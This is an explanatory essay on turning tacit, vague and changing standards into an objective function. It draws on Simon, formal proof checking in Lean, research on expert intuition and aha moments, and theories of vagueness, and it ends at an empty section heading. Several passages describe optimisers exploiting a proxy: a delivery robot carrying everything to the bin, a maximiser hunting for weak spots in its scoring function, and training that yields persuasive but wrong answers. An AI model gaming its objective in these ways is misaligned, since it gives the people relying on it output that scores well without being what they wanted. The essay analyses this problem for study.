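# Formalising what counts as a satisfactory answer: tacit, vague and changing standards in an objective function

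## The problem of saying what counts as a good answer

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to every possible answer to a problem, and a system is built to make that number as high as possible. Route planners, chess programs and the training of language models all depend on one. Writing the rule is easy when people already measure what they want, such as the length of a route. It is much harder when they want a good explanation or a well-designed house, because people often recognise a good one when they see it but cannot say what makes it good. Philosophers, psychologists, examiners and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have studied how to turn that recognition into something a machine can compute, and whether anyone should expect to succeed.

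### An editor with three drafts

Suppose a reader asks a magazine "Why do we dream?", and the editor has three draft answers. Draft A goes through the main theories one by one, accurately but rather dully. Draft B starts with the puzzle of why a sleeping brain would make up stories, uses the theories to work on it, and identifies where evidence is lacking. Draft C is short, funny and more confident than the science justifies. The editor picks B. When a colleague asks why, the editor can only say that it "just seems right".

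That is enough for a magazine. But suppose the publisher now wants a computer to search for answers like B by trying thousands of candidates for each question. The editor can't read them all, so the computer needs a function f to score them in the editor's place. So far, the editor's judgments establish only that f(B) > f(A) and f(B) > f(C). They don't determine whether A is better than C, how far ahead B is, or what score a fourth draft should get. A function that counted question marks would satisfy both inequalities if B had the most, and so would one that measured exactly what the editor cares about. The remark "just seems right" is no help in choosing between these functions.

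Building f takes much more than making a choice. The function has to assign a number to every answer the system might produce, including strange ones that no human writer would submit. It has to put them all on one scale, so that A's accuracy can be compared with C's liveliness. A machine has to be able to compute the number without consulting the editor, and somebody has to settle all this before the search starts.

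The AI textbook chapter *Designing Agents* gives an example of an instruction that leaves out part of what the person wants. Someone asks a delivery robot to take all of the trash to the garbage can. The only way to guarantee that no trash stays behind may be to carry everything there, trash or not, which nobody wants. The instruction included only one criterion, a property by which to judge the result. A standard is everything a judge applies to an answer: the criteria, their weights and the level that counts as good enough. The person's standard also included "leave the furniture alone", which they never thought to mention.

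### Tacit, vague and changing standards

Standards resist being written down for several different reasons, which are easy to run together.

A standard is tacit when a judge can apply it but cannot fully state it. For example, people usually recognise a friend's face instantly, and they do so consistently from day to day, yet hardly anyone could write a description that would let a stranger pick the friend out of a crowd. So a tacit standard can still be fairly sharp and quite stable.

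Vagueness is a different problem from tacitness. A vague predicate is a word, such as "clear" or "satisfactory", that has borderline cases and no agreed cut-off. Philosophers have rival theories of how such words work. When applied to an answer, "short" is vague but not tacit, because the editor can state exactly what it depends on, the number of words, but can't find a word count at which answers stop being short.

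A changing standard is one that people revise because of something they learn. Suppose the magazine has a limit of 300 words, finds that readers happily finish longer pieces, and raises the limit to 400. The rule was explicit and precise the whole time, even though it changed.

The remedies have little in common. A large record of the editor's past choices may help a machine imitate a tacit standard, but it will not show where "short" ends if the editor has no settled view, and the older choices become misleading once the standard has changed. "Just seems right" could well involve all three problems: a feel for explanation that the editor can't put into words, a vague limit on how much uncertainty a reader will accept, and an idea of a good answer about dreams that was still forming while the editor read the drafts.

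### Simon on ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, took up a more general version of the question of whether machines can solve problems like the editor's. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six characteristics and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of them. The first, which matters most here, is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, along with a process that a machine could carry out to apply it. The other five concern the search. The solver must be able to represent the start, the goal and everything in between, the available moves, any knowledge it gains on the way, and the real effects of acting in the world, all with a practicable amount of computation.

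Chess shows that the two halves of the first condition can come apart. In principle "best move" is perfectly well defined. In practice no machine can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so a chess program maximises an approximate evaluation function instead. Simon pointed out that a program can find the move that maximises this function and still be far from the move that wins. The evaluation function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that is really wanted. (Chess programs have since become much stronger than any human, and they still work from approximate evaluations. A proxy can be very good.)

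Designing a house fails the condition more thoroughly, because at the start there is no definite criterion to approximate. The client tells the architect something about the size of the family and names a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. Most of the other requirements turn up during the work. For example, the need to keep the house at 70 degrees doesn't have to be in the brief, because the architect will remember it or find it in a handbook when designing the heating system. But the architect may satisfy a requirement early on and then break it with a later change, perhaps without noticing. Some requirements never come to mind at all, and others are sacrificed when requirements conflict. Simon quotes an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments had a say in the final arrangements and regularly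 discovered late in the process that their demands overlapped and they had to compromise.

At any given moment, though, the architect or the naval engineer is working on a fairly well-defined task. Simon called the whole problem "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large". He concluded, with what he thought was only a slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, "only ISPs that have been formalized for problem solvers", where ISP stands for ill-structured problem. Someone formalizes such a problem by deciding what will count as a solution. For the editor, the problem "find the answer with the highest f" does not exist until someone has chosen f, and that choice may deserve more scrutiny than anything the search finds.

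An obvious objection is that all the real thinking then happens during the formalising, and the machine only does what is left over. Simon repeated a reply he had made before with his collaborator Allen Newell. If the objection were right, a person given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, since its structure would carry over to the rest. He granted that much of the effort goes into providing structure, but he was optimistic that machines could do this too, using a solver that works on the current subproblem and a large memory that keeps interrupting with new goals and constraints.

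Simon's account is convincing for the heating system, since "70 degrees" is in a handbook in a form anyone can test. It is less convincing for the editor, who has a feeling on reading B but no testable requirement. And a criterion that nobody has thought of yet is not stored in any memory. The account explains how criteria can arrive in the middle of the work, but it explains much less about where new ones come from.

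### A proof that a machine can check

Simon's example of a problem that meets the first condition was proving theorems in formal logic with a mechanical proof checker. His doubts about theorem proving concerned the other conditions, especially the ban on bringing in ideas from outside the original formulation. Mechanical checking now works on a far larger scale than in 1973, and it is a good illustration of what a fully mechanised criterion covers.

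*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software does the checking, and the program most popular among mathematicians is Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on the prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors that same day, and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that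 the proof is correct. None of this required anyone to understand the argument. If correctness is all that counts, the objective function is simple, with a value of 1 if the checkers accept the proof and 0 if they don't.

Humans still have to make one judgement at the start, which is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims about Lean proofs, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would quickly spot this mistake in two lines of code. Such mistakes are harder to spot when the definitions behind a statement run to thousands of lines, as they do for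 the classification of finite simple groups. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that automation cannot remove this step. A mechanical check relates one formal object to another, whereas the question as mathematicians understand it is found in papers, seminars, examples and habits of use. The step was safe for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's standard library. The case still fits Simon's remark rather well, since even a problem this clearly defined had to be formalised by somebody first.

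The checkers can't establish whether the proof explains anything. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check without understanding the argument, from an intelligible notion, on which a proof lets mathematicians see what makes the result true and use the ideas elsewhere. Proofs used to meet both standards together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping the ideas behind it. AI has made it possible to meet the first without the second. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new results in order of how "digested" they were, with the Riemann proof last. That proof had arrived only as Lean code, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports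 that no paper in ordinary language accompanied it.

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the mass release of unreadable proofs a kind of industrial pollution. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it, since some mistaken attempts turned out to be exceptionally valuable. Hales, by contrast, puts consistency and reliability first. "Pollution" seems too strong for the Riemann case, where a correct proof settles a question that had been open since 1859. Everyone in this dispute could accept the checkers' verdict and still disagree, which suggests that they are applying more than one criterion.

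A much simpler theorem illustrates the second criterion. The square root of 2 is not a fraction a/b of whole numbers. If it were, a² would equal 2b². The classic proof takes a/b in lowest terms and shows that this equation cannot hold. Another proof counts factors of 2. Every square has an even number of them, so a² has an even number and 2b² has an odd number, and they cannot be equal. Both proofs are correct, but the second also lets the reader see what the result depends on. If 4 replaces 2, both counts are even and the argument fails, as it should, because the square root of 4 is a whole number.

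In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner tried to define an explanatory proof as one that makes it evident that the result depends on a characterising property of the thing in question, so that one can see how the theorem changes or fails as the thing varies. Critics have mostly shown that this definition does not cover all explanatory proofs. Even without an adequate definition, mathematicians seem to share a standard. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues showed 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs of the same proposition and asked which proof better accounted for why it holds. The mathematicians' agreement was extremely high, and some of their rankings contradicted what philosophers had written about which types of proof explain. An earlier study, in which 112 mathematicians rated a single proof against 20 adjectives, had found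 no such agreement, though "explanatory" was not among the adjectives.

The result makes it hard to dismiss explanatory value as personal taste, although it covers only one proposition, and people can agree on a ranking without any short rule behind it. Much like the editor, these mathematicians could consistently pick the better proof, but the best-known attempt to write down what they were picking does not quite work.

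### Three questions about a standard

To work out how to turn the editor's standard into a trustworthy objective function, it helps to ask three separate questions, because a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

The editor might be able to express the standard by listing criteria, or by making enough choices for a machine to learn the pattern. Either way, the test is whether the objective function f ranks ordinary drafts roughly as the editor would. The first question, though, is whether the feeling behind the editor's ranking is a guide to quality.

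A function f can agree with the editor about A, B and C, and about the next hundred drafts from human writers, and still fail when it is optimised, by giving its highest score to something the editor would throw away. Searching for the maximum of f is in effect a search for its weak spots, which the human writers were not trying to find.

Another question is whether f stays valid as people learn. The editor who has read B may want something different from the next answer about dreams, and may be right to. A magazine that froze f on the day the editor chose B would keep getting answers that suited what the editor wanted that day. Some critics would put this question ahead of the rest. The physicist David Deutsch, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, holds that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations,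 which a function fixed in advance does not allow.

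## What a feeling of rightness is evidence of

Before anyone turns the editor's preference for draft B into a function, they should decide whether the preference is worth encoding. The feeling that B "just seems right" might come from judgement trained by reading ten thousand drafts, or from reading B straight after a dull one. The editor can't necessarily tell which, and a function that imitates the editor perfectly will reproduce the preference either way.

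### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known defence of judgements like the editor's. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. In another, psychologists showed people a long series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but couldn't say which syllables they were. Polanyi argued that people attend from one thing to another. They rely on the syllable while attending to the shock, much as a reader relies on the letters of a word while attending to its meaning.

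Polanyi also pointed out that cyclists follow a rule that hardly any of them know. They correct a tilt by steering along a curve whose sharpness is proportional to the angle of tilt divided by the square of their speed. Learning this formula doesn't teach anyone to ride, but the formula exists and is short, so the editor's failure to state a rule doesn't show that there is none to write down.

An unexplained feeling of rightness isn't proof of knowledge. A gambler can't explain his confidence in a lucky number any better than a cyclist can explain balance. In Polanyi's examples, though, anyone can check the success, since the cyclist stays up and the anticipated shock arrives.

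### Does seeming right count for anything?

Some philosophers think a feeling of rightness counts as evidence even before anyone has checked how often such feelings are correct. Michael Huemer calls this view phenomenal conservatism and sets it out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*. On this view, if something seems true to a person who has no grounds for doubt, that person has at least some justification for believing it. A seeming is an experience, not a belief, so a stick half under water can still look bent to someone who knows it is straight.

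Grounds for doubt, which philosophers call defeaters, come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false, as when a sleep researcher finds a serious error in draft B. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the seeming is unreliable, whether or not it is right. The editor would have an undercutting defeater if they learned that B came from an old friend whose style they have always liked.

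Huemer's most ambitious argument is that denying the view is self-defeating. Every belief that is a serious candidate for being justified ultimately rests on how things seem, and a belief is justified only if what it rests on can justify it. So if seemings justify nothing, no belief is justified, including the belief that seemings justify nothing. The philosopher Laurence BonJour replied that this shows at most that some seemings justify beliefs, and others might not. That reply seems right, and it leaves open whether the editor's seeming is of a kind that justifies beliefs.

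The most important objection here concerns seemings with a bad origin. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. Her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, without her realising it. By Huemer's principle, the look of his face now gives her some justification for the belief that produced it. Defenders answer that Jill may be irrational, or to blame, even though her belief is justified. They may be right, but the person building an objective function is interested instead in how often Jill is right about faces, which they can check in ways that she can't.

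The principle also provides only "some" justification, and Huemer allows that beliefs with serious practical consequences may need more. The editor's feeling is probably good enough for publishing one draft. Using it to score thousands of drafts that nobody will read first is riskier, because any fault in the feeling will affect every score.

### When experts' intuitions deserve trust

Psychologists have asked what a good record depends on. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had expected to disagree, but in 2009 they published a joint answer, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, with good results. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and remained sure even after the training school's statistics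 showed that the assessments were close to worthless.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition that depends on two conditions. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with the outcome, even if the expert can't name them, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular cases. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

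Kahneman and Klein found "no subjective marker" that separates correct intuitions from the products of a crude mental shortcut. To judge an intuition, they recommend looking at the environment and the person's history of learning that environment, rather than at the person's confidence.

There is good reason to trust a chess master's feeling that a move is right. Chess positions contain real regularities, and by one estimate a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, learned over about a decade of serious play. Players also get clear feedback, because every game ends in a result and a computer can now check any move within seconds.

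Kahneman and Klein didn't discuss literary editors, but their conditions suggest that an editor's intuition is only partly reliable. Feedback on whether a piece was any good arrives late and also reflects the cover, the season and the author's fame. The editor never learns how the rejected drafts would have done. A magazine that promotes the pieces its editor likes will also make some of them succeed. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of this, an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected patients himself and made his predictions come true.

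Some of an editor's tasks have much better feedback. An editor who suspects that readers will get lost in the third paragraph can give the draft to a colleague and find out in ten minutes. So it would be reasonable to trust an experienced editor about where readers get lost but doubt the same editor's sense of which essays will last. Kahneman and Klein think that such patchy expertise is the norm, and they mention auditors who are good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

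Philosophers get good feedback on only some of their judgments. A philosopher who presents an argument with a gap in it will usually hear about the gap soon, so a trained feeling that a step doesn't follow is probably some evidence that it doesn't. But nobody ever finds out whether free will exists. The feedback on that sort of question is mostly other philosophers' agreement or disagreement, and a person who learns from agreement will become good at predicting agreement. Kahneman and Klein accept experts' consensus as a mark of expertise only where there is evidence that it reflects some objective kind of success. The mathematicians agreed closely about which proofs explain, but their agreement isn't itself evidence of such success.

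### Experiments on sudden insight

The feeling of rightness is strongest when an answer arrives all at once, in an "aha" moment. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016) tested whether such answers are more often correct. They gave people short puzzles with a limit of 15 or 16 seconds each. In one type, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and had to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("apple"). After each answer, they reported whether it had come by insight or step-by-step analysis.

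*Hints and the Aha-Accuracy Effect in Insight Problem Solving* (Strickland, Wiley and Ohlsson, 2022) tabulates results from three of the four experiments. On the word puzzles, with 38 participants, 94% of the insight answers were correct, against 78% of the others. The figures were 98% and 92% for anagrams, and 79% and 63% for rebus puzzles, in which the layout of the letters is a clue. The fourth experiment asked people to identify scrambled images and had the widest gap, 78% against 42%, according to the university press release *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They're Probably Right* (Otto).

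Part of the gap seems to come from guessing. In the word puzzles, 34% of the answers given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of the earlier ones, and people attributed most of the late mistakes to analysis. So the experiments compared insights with a mixture of careful reasoning and late guesses. When other researchers told people which approach to use, accuracy was 50% with either (*Mind wandering "Ahas" versus mindful reasoning*). Waiting for an insight may therefore work no better than analysis, even if an answer that happens to arrive with an insight is likely to be right.

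The basic pattern holds in other studies. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports 63% against 38% on similar word puzzles, with more than 400 participants. Strickland and colleagues found no significant effect on matchstick puzzles when they gave no hints, but that group had only 46 people, and the raw difference was 17 percentage points, about the same as in Salvi's word puzzles. The lack of significance seems more likely to reflect the small sample than a real exception.

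All these puzzles have an answer that the experimenter knows, and the feeling is about that answer. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested what happens when the feeling comes from something else. They gave 300 people statements with one word scrambled, such as "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". The islands belong to Australia, and unscrambling "Indonesia" is no evidence about who owns them. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, reports that there were 26 statements, half of them false, and that people had 20 seconds to unscramble each word before seeing the solution. They then reported whether they had had an aha moment and rated how true the statement was. They solved about 60% of the anagrams. Solving one raised the truth rating, and solving it with an aha raised it further, for false statements as well as true ones.

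A larger study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used claims that are hard to prove or refute, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". Two samples of 1,500 people rated such claims on a scale from 1 to 12. In the first sample, the average rating was 7.21 when people reported an aha and 6.35 when they didn't. In the second, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. These differences are small, and people reported the aha after rating the claim, so some may have reported one because they already liked the claim. A further experiment reduces this worry by randomly assigning people to solve the anagram either as part of the claim or ten seconds before seeing it. The average rating was 6.94 when the anagram was part of the claim and 5.98 when it came earlier. The lower figure is almost exactly the average for people who rated the claim before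 solving anything.

So the feeling carries information about the puzzle, but it can also attach to unrelated things present at the time. The closest evidence to editing is *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, participants recorded their most creative idea of the day, how creative it seemed and whether it had come with an aha. Six months later they rated the same ideas again. The writers had first rated their aha ideas highly but now rated them lower, while the physicists rated theirs the same or higher. Participants made the later ratings themselves, so these aren't an independent measure of quality, and the writers were judging their own ideas, whereas an editor judges someone else's draft. Still, the result fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since physicists'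 ideas are more often tested against something that can prove them wrong.

### Trout on the sense of understanding

The editor wants an explanation of why people dream, and explanations produce a particular feeling of rightness, the sense that one now understands. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that this sense is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. Ptolemy was satisfied that the earth sits at the centre of the universe, and Galen was satisfied that black bile causes melancholy. Trout thinks people have been mistaken more often than not when they felt they understood something.

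Trout traces much of the feeling to two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, typically remembering that they had given higher odds to the things they believed had happened. Explanations always come after the fact, so they can easily seem inevitable in the same false way. Overconfidence appeared when people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent. When they put the odds that they were correct at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. Trout worries that scientists who feel satisfied with an explanation will stop looking for a better one.

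The same figures also suggest a limit to the argument. When people gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85 to 90% of the time. They were far too confident, but 85 to 90% is still better than 73%, so stronger confidence did go with more correct answers. An objective function that only has to rank answers can still work with a badly overconfident judge, provided the judge is more confident in the better answers. Trout's historical cases are more worrying, because in them the feeling of rightness accompanied the wrong theory.

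The philosopher Henk de Regt responded to Trout's challenge in *Discussion note* (2004), which rejects Trout's purely objective view of explanation and defends a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters for knowledge. (Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had misread him.) In 2005, de Regt and Dennis Dieks defined a theory as intelligible to scientists when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Other people can test this ability. The magazine could ask readers of draft B what each theory predicts about someone woken in the middle of a dream, instead of asking whether they feel that they understand dreaming. Trout could be right about the feeling and de Regt about the ability, but only the ability looks safe to put into an objective.

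### Three things the feeling can be

The evidence so far covers feelings that do quite different jobs, and an objective function should treat them differently.

Sometimes the feeling detects a fact that exists independently of it. The infant has an infection whether or not the nurse feels uneasy. In such cases the fact is the target and the feeling is only a way of measuring it, so a better measure should replace the feeling when one becomes available. Even a model of the judge can be a better measure. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the same weights every time.

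In other cases the feeling is part of the quality itself. A joke that would amuse nobody under any circumstances isn't funny. Elegance is probably similar, although the length of an elegant proof doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. An objective for humour has to target people's reactions because there is no separate property to target instead. Somebody must then specify whose reactions count and in what conditions. David Hume's essay on taste (1757) proposed judges with practice, delicate perception and freedom from prejudice. One bored reader can be wrong about a joke, but it is hard to see how every suitable reader could be.

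The feeling can also be a by-product of ease or familiarity. Downes (2017) quotes a later book by Trout, which claims that people like what is easy to process and get a stronger sense of understanding from it. Downes adds that the same ease can sustain completely mistaken views of the world. The objective should exclude a feeling of this kind, because it would otherwise reward a system for smooth and familiar answers whether or not they are true. Training can in fact produce answers that are persuasive but wrong.

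A two-step test can usually distinguish these. The first step is to keep the answer fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the typeface, the author's name or the order of the drafts. Any part of the feeling that changes as a result is a by-product, as the ten-second gap showed for the anagrams. The second step is to ask whether all suitable judges could share what remains of the feeling and still be mistaken. If they could, the feeling is supposed to detect something, and we should find an independent check and see how often the feeling agrees with it. If they couldn't, the feeling is part of the quality being judged.

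The first step relies on a prior decision about what shouldn't matter, and no experiment can settle which conditions are proper. Most jokes are less funny the second time, yet nobody concludes that the first laugh was a mistake, because hearing a joke fresh is one of the proper conditions for judging it.

The editor's liking for B probably has several sources. Some of it may be a sense that B presents the gaps in the science honestly, which a sleep researcher can check. Another part is enjoyment of how B builds up its puzzle, which can be checked by seeing whether the magazine's readers enjoy it too. And some of it may be relief after draft A, which should fade if the editor rereads the three drafts next week in a different order.

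## Turning a vague word into a number or a threshold

Suppose the editor realises they like draft B partly because it is concise. A computer can count words, so conciseness should be one of the easier criteria to specify. (It also depends on how much an answer has to cover, but all the answers here are to the same question.) The editor still has to say which word counts are concise, and an argument from the fourth century BC seems to rule out every reply.

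### The sorites argument

A 100-word answer to "Why do we dream?" is concise. One extra word never turns a concise answer into a long one. So a 101-word answer is concise, a 102-word answer is too, and after 9,900 such steps, so is a 10,000-word answer. The argument works equally well in reverse. A 10,000-word answer is long, and cutting one word never makes a long answer concise, so the 100-word answer is long.

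According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the original version, about grains and heaps, is usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, so people suspect the premise about one extra word. Philosophers call a word tolerant if a premise like this holds for it.

An objective function can't be tolerant. Suppose f is 1 for concise answers and 0 for all others. If f is 1 at 100 words and 0 at 10,000, then somewhere between them adding a single word changes f from 1 to 0. A function with intermediate values can spread the drop over many words, but it must still give some neighbouring lengths different values. So the builder has to decide what is wrong with the premise that one word never makes a difference, or at least act as if they had. *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018)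 names three of the most popular accounts: the epistemic theory, the degree theory and supervaluationism.

Suppose everyone competent agrees that answers of up to 200 words are concise and that answers over 300 words aren't. Any cut-off between the two would be equally reasonable.

### Three accounts of "concise"

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defends the epistemic theory, thinks "concise" already has an exact cut-off, say 263 words. Speakers' use of the word fixes the cut-off, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. On his view, the premise that adding one word to a concise answer always leaves it concise is false at 263 words. Nobody can find the cut-off because knowledge of this kind needs a margin for error. People can know that an answer is concise only if slightly longer answers are also concise, since otherwise they would be right by luck.

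On this view, the ideal objective drops from 1 to 0 at the hidden cut-off. The builder doesn't know where the cut-off is, but can score an answer of n words by the probability that it falls within the cut-off. Between 200 and 300 words, that probability is (300 − n)/100, so a 250-word answer scores 0.5 and a 280-word answer scores 0.2.

Even supporters admit that the hidden cut-off is hard to believe. Hartry Field thinks that nobody rational could worry about having crossed the exact line into old age a moment ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* replies for the epistemicist that someone who bets against every possible threshold, one at a time, must lose one of the bets, so they should give each threshold a small chance of being the real one. But they lose a bet only if there is a threshold, which Field doubts.

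*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines membership of a class as a grade from 0 to 1. In the class of numbers "much greater than 1", for example, 5 might have a grade of 0.01, 10 a grade of 0.2 and 100 a grade of 0.95. Zadeh called such assignments precise but subjective, and said that the idea was not statistical at all. A grade of 0.5 for a 250-word answer means that the answer is half concise, not that it has an even chance of being concise, so there is no uncertainty for further evidence to resolve.

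Philosophers who read these grades as degrees of truth can explain the sorites paradox as a series of nearly true steps that add up to a falsehood. If the grade falls steadily from 1 at 200 words to 0 at 300, each extra word lowers the grade by 0.01, and on a standard way of scoring "if" statements, each of the hundred steps is 99% true. The weakness of this view is that nothing obvious makes a 250-word answer concise to degree 0.5 rather than 0.47. Mark Sainsbury also objected that the theory replaces one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, and "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". That seems too harsh if the grades are only a model, since adding lines can improve an approximation, as a polygon gets closer to a circle when it gains sides.

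*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a gap in a word's meaning that people could fill in different ways. A precisification draws a sharp line, such as "at most 240 words" for "concise", and is admissible if it fits what the word already means. A vague claim is true if it holds on every admissible precisification, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. So it is true that a 180-word answer is concise, but neither true nor false that a 250-word answer is. The premise that one extra word never stops an answer being concise is false, because every precisification has a length at which one more word does. Critics find it odd that "there is a longest concise length" is true when it isn't true of any particular length that it is the longest.

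On Fine's account, the strict objective gives 1 only to answers that are concise on every precisification, meaning those of up to 200 words. A builder who wants a more gradual objective can use the share of precisifications on which an answer is concise. Fine's theory doesn't supply these shares, so somebody has to decide how to count precisifications. If every cut-off between 200 and 300 counts equally, the share is (300 − n)/100 again. Three theories that disagree about what vagueness is can therefore produce the same curve, and someone with only one criterion to encode can mostly ignore the dispute.

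### Concise and clear

The theories give different results when an answer has to be both concise and clear. Suppose a 250-word answer is borderline on both counts, with a grade of 0.5 for each. Zadeh's main rule for "and" takes the lower of the two grades, which gives 0.5. He also defined a product, which gives 0.25. The share of precisifications on which the answer is both concise and clear could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

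The share of precisifications that make the answer both concise and clear depends on how the two cut-offs vary together. If lenient readers are lenient about everything, the precisifications that make the answer concise also make it clear, and the share is 0.5. If the cut-offs are independent, the share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the disagreement may be between experts, who follow the answer easily but find 250 words too many, and beginners, who are happy with the length but get lost. If every precisification matches one group or the other, none does both, and the share is 0.

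Fine used a similar case to argue that no rule can work from the two scores alone. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the lines would make it both, but "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled. Yet the parts of both sentences are all equally borderline. In the editor's case, "concise and concise" should get 0.5 and "concise and not concise" should get 0. A rule that uses only the scores has the same inputs, 0.5 and 0.5, both times, so it must give the same result. The minimum rule gives the contradiction 0.5, and the product rule gives it 0.25.

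The minimum rule has some intuition behind it. Stephen Schiffer imagines Donald, who is borderline old and borderline bald, and argues that we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each separately. This is fairly plausible for age and baldness, but much less so for criteria that affect each other, such as brevity and clarity, since cutting words from an answer often changes how clear it is.

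### What a maximiser does with each version

A maximiser, a system that searches for the highest-scoring answer, may produce an answer right on a border every time, whereas human writers do so only occasionally. Suppose longer answers are more thorough, and the objective gives an answer of n words a thoroughness score of n/400, reaching its maximum of 1 at 400 words. The conciseness score is 1 up to 200 words, then falls steadily to 0 at 300.

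| What the system maximises | Length it chooses | Thoroughness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, with a hard limit of 300 words | 300 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Thoroughness, if the answer is concise on every precisification | 200 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The lower of the two scores | 240 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The product of the two scores | 200 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the hard limit, every word up to the 300th raises the score without any penalty, so the system always writes exactly 300 words. The editor presumably chose 300 as the most they would accept, but now gets that length every time. The same limit would have worked well for a human writer who usually stops at around 220 words.

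*Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment* (Bellman and Zadeh, 1970) proposed the rule in the third row. It treats goals and constraints, such as "the cost should not be substantially higher than α", alike as fuzzy classes, and looks for the option with the highest grade in all of them together. The rule gives a sensible compromise here. If an answer on the wrong side of Williamson's hidden cut-off is worth nothing, the expected score is thoroughness multiplied by the probability of being concise, which gives the fourth row.

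Adding the two scores is riskier. The conciseness score is already at its minimum for any answer over 300 words, so if thoroughness kept rising at the same rate past 400 words, any answer over 600 words would score higher than the best short one.

The chosen lengths differ by up to 100 words, although every row starts from the same facts about "concise". The builder's choice of formula therefore matters a good deal, even when the builder and the editor agree completely about which answers are borderline.

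### The probability that a judge says yes

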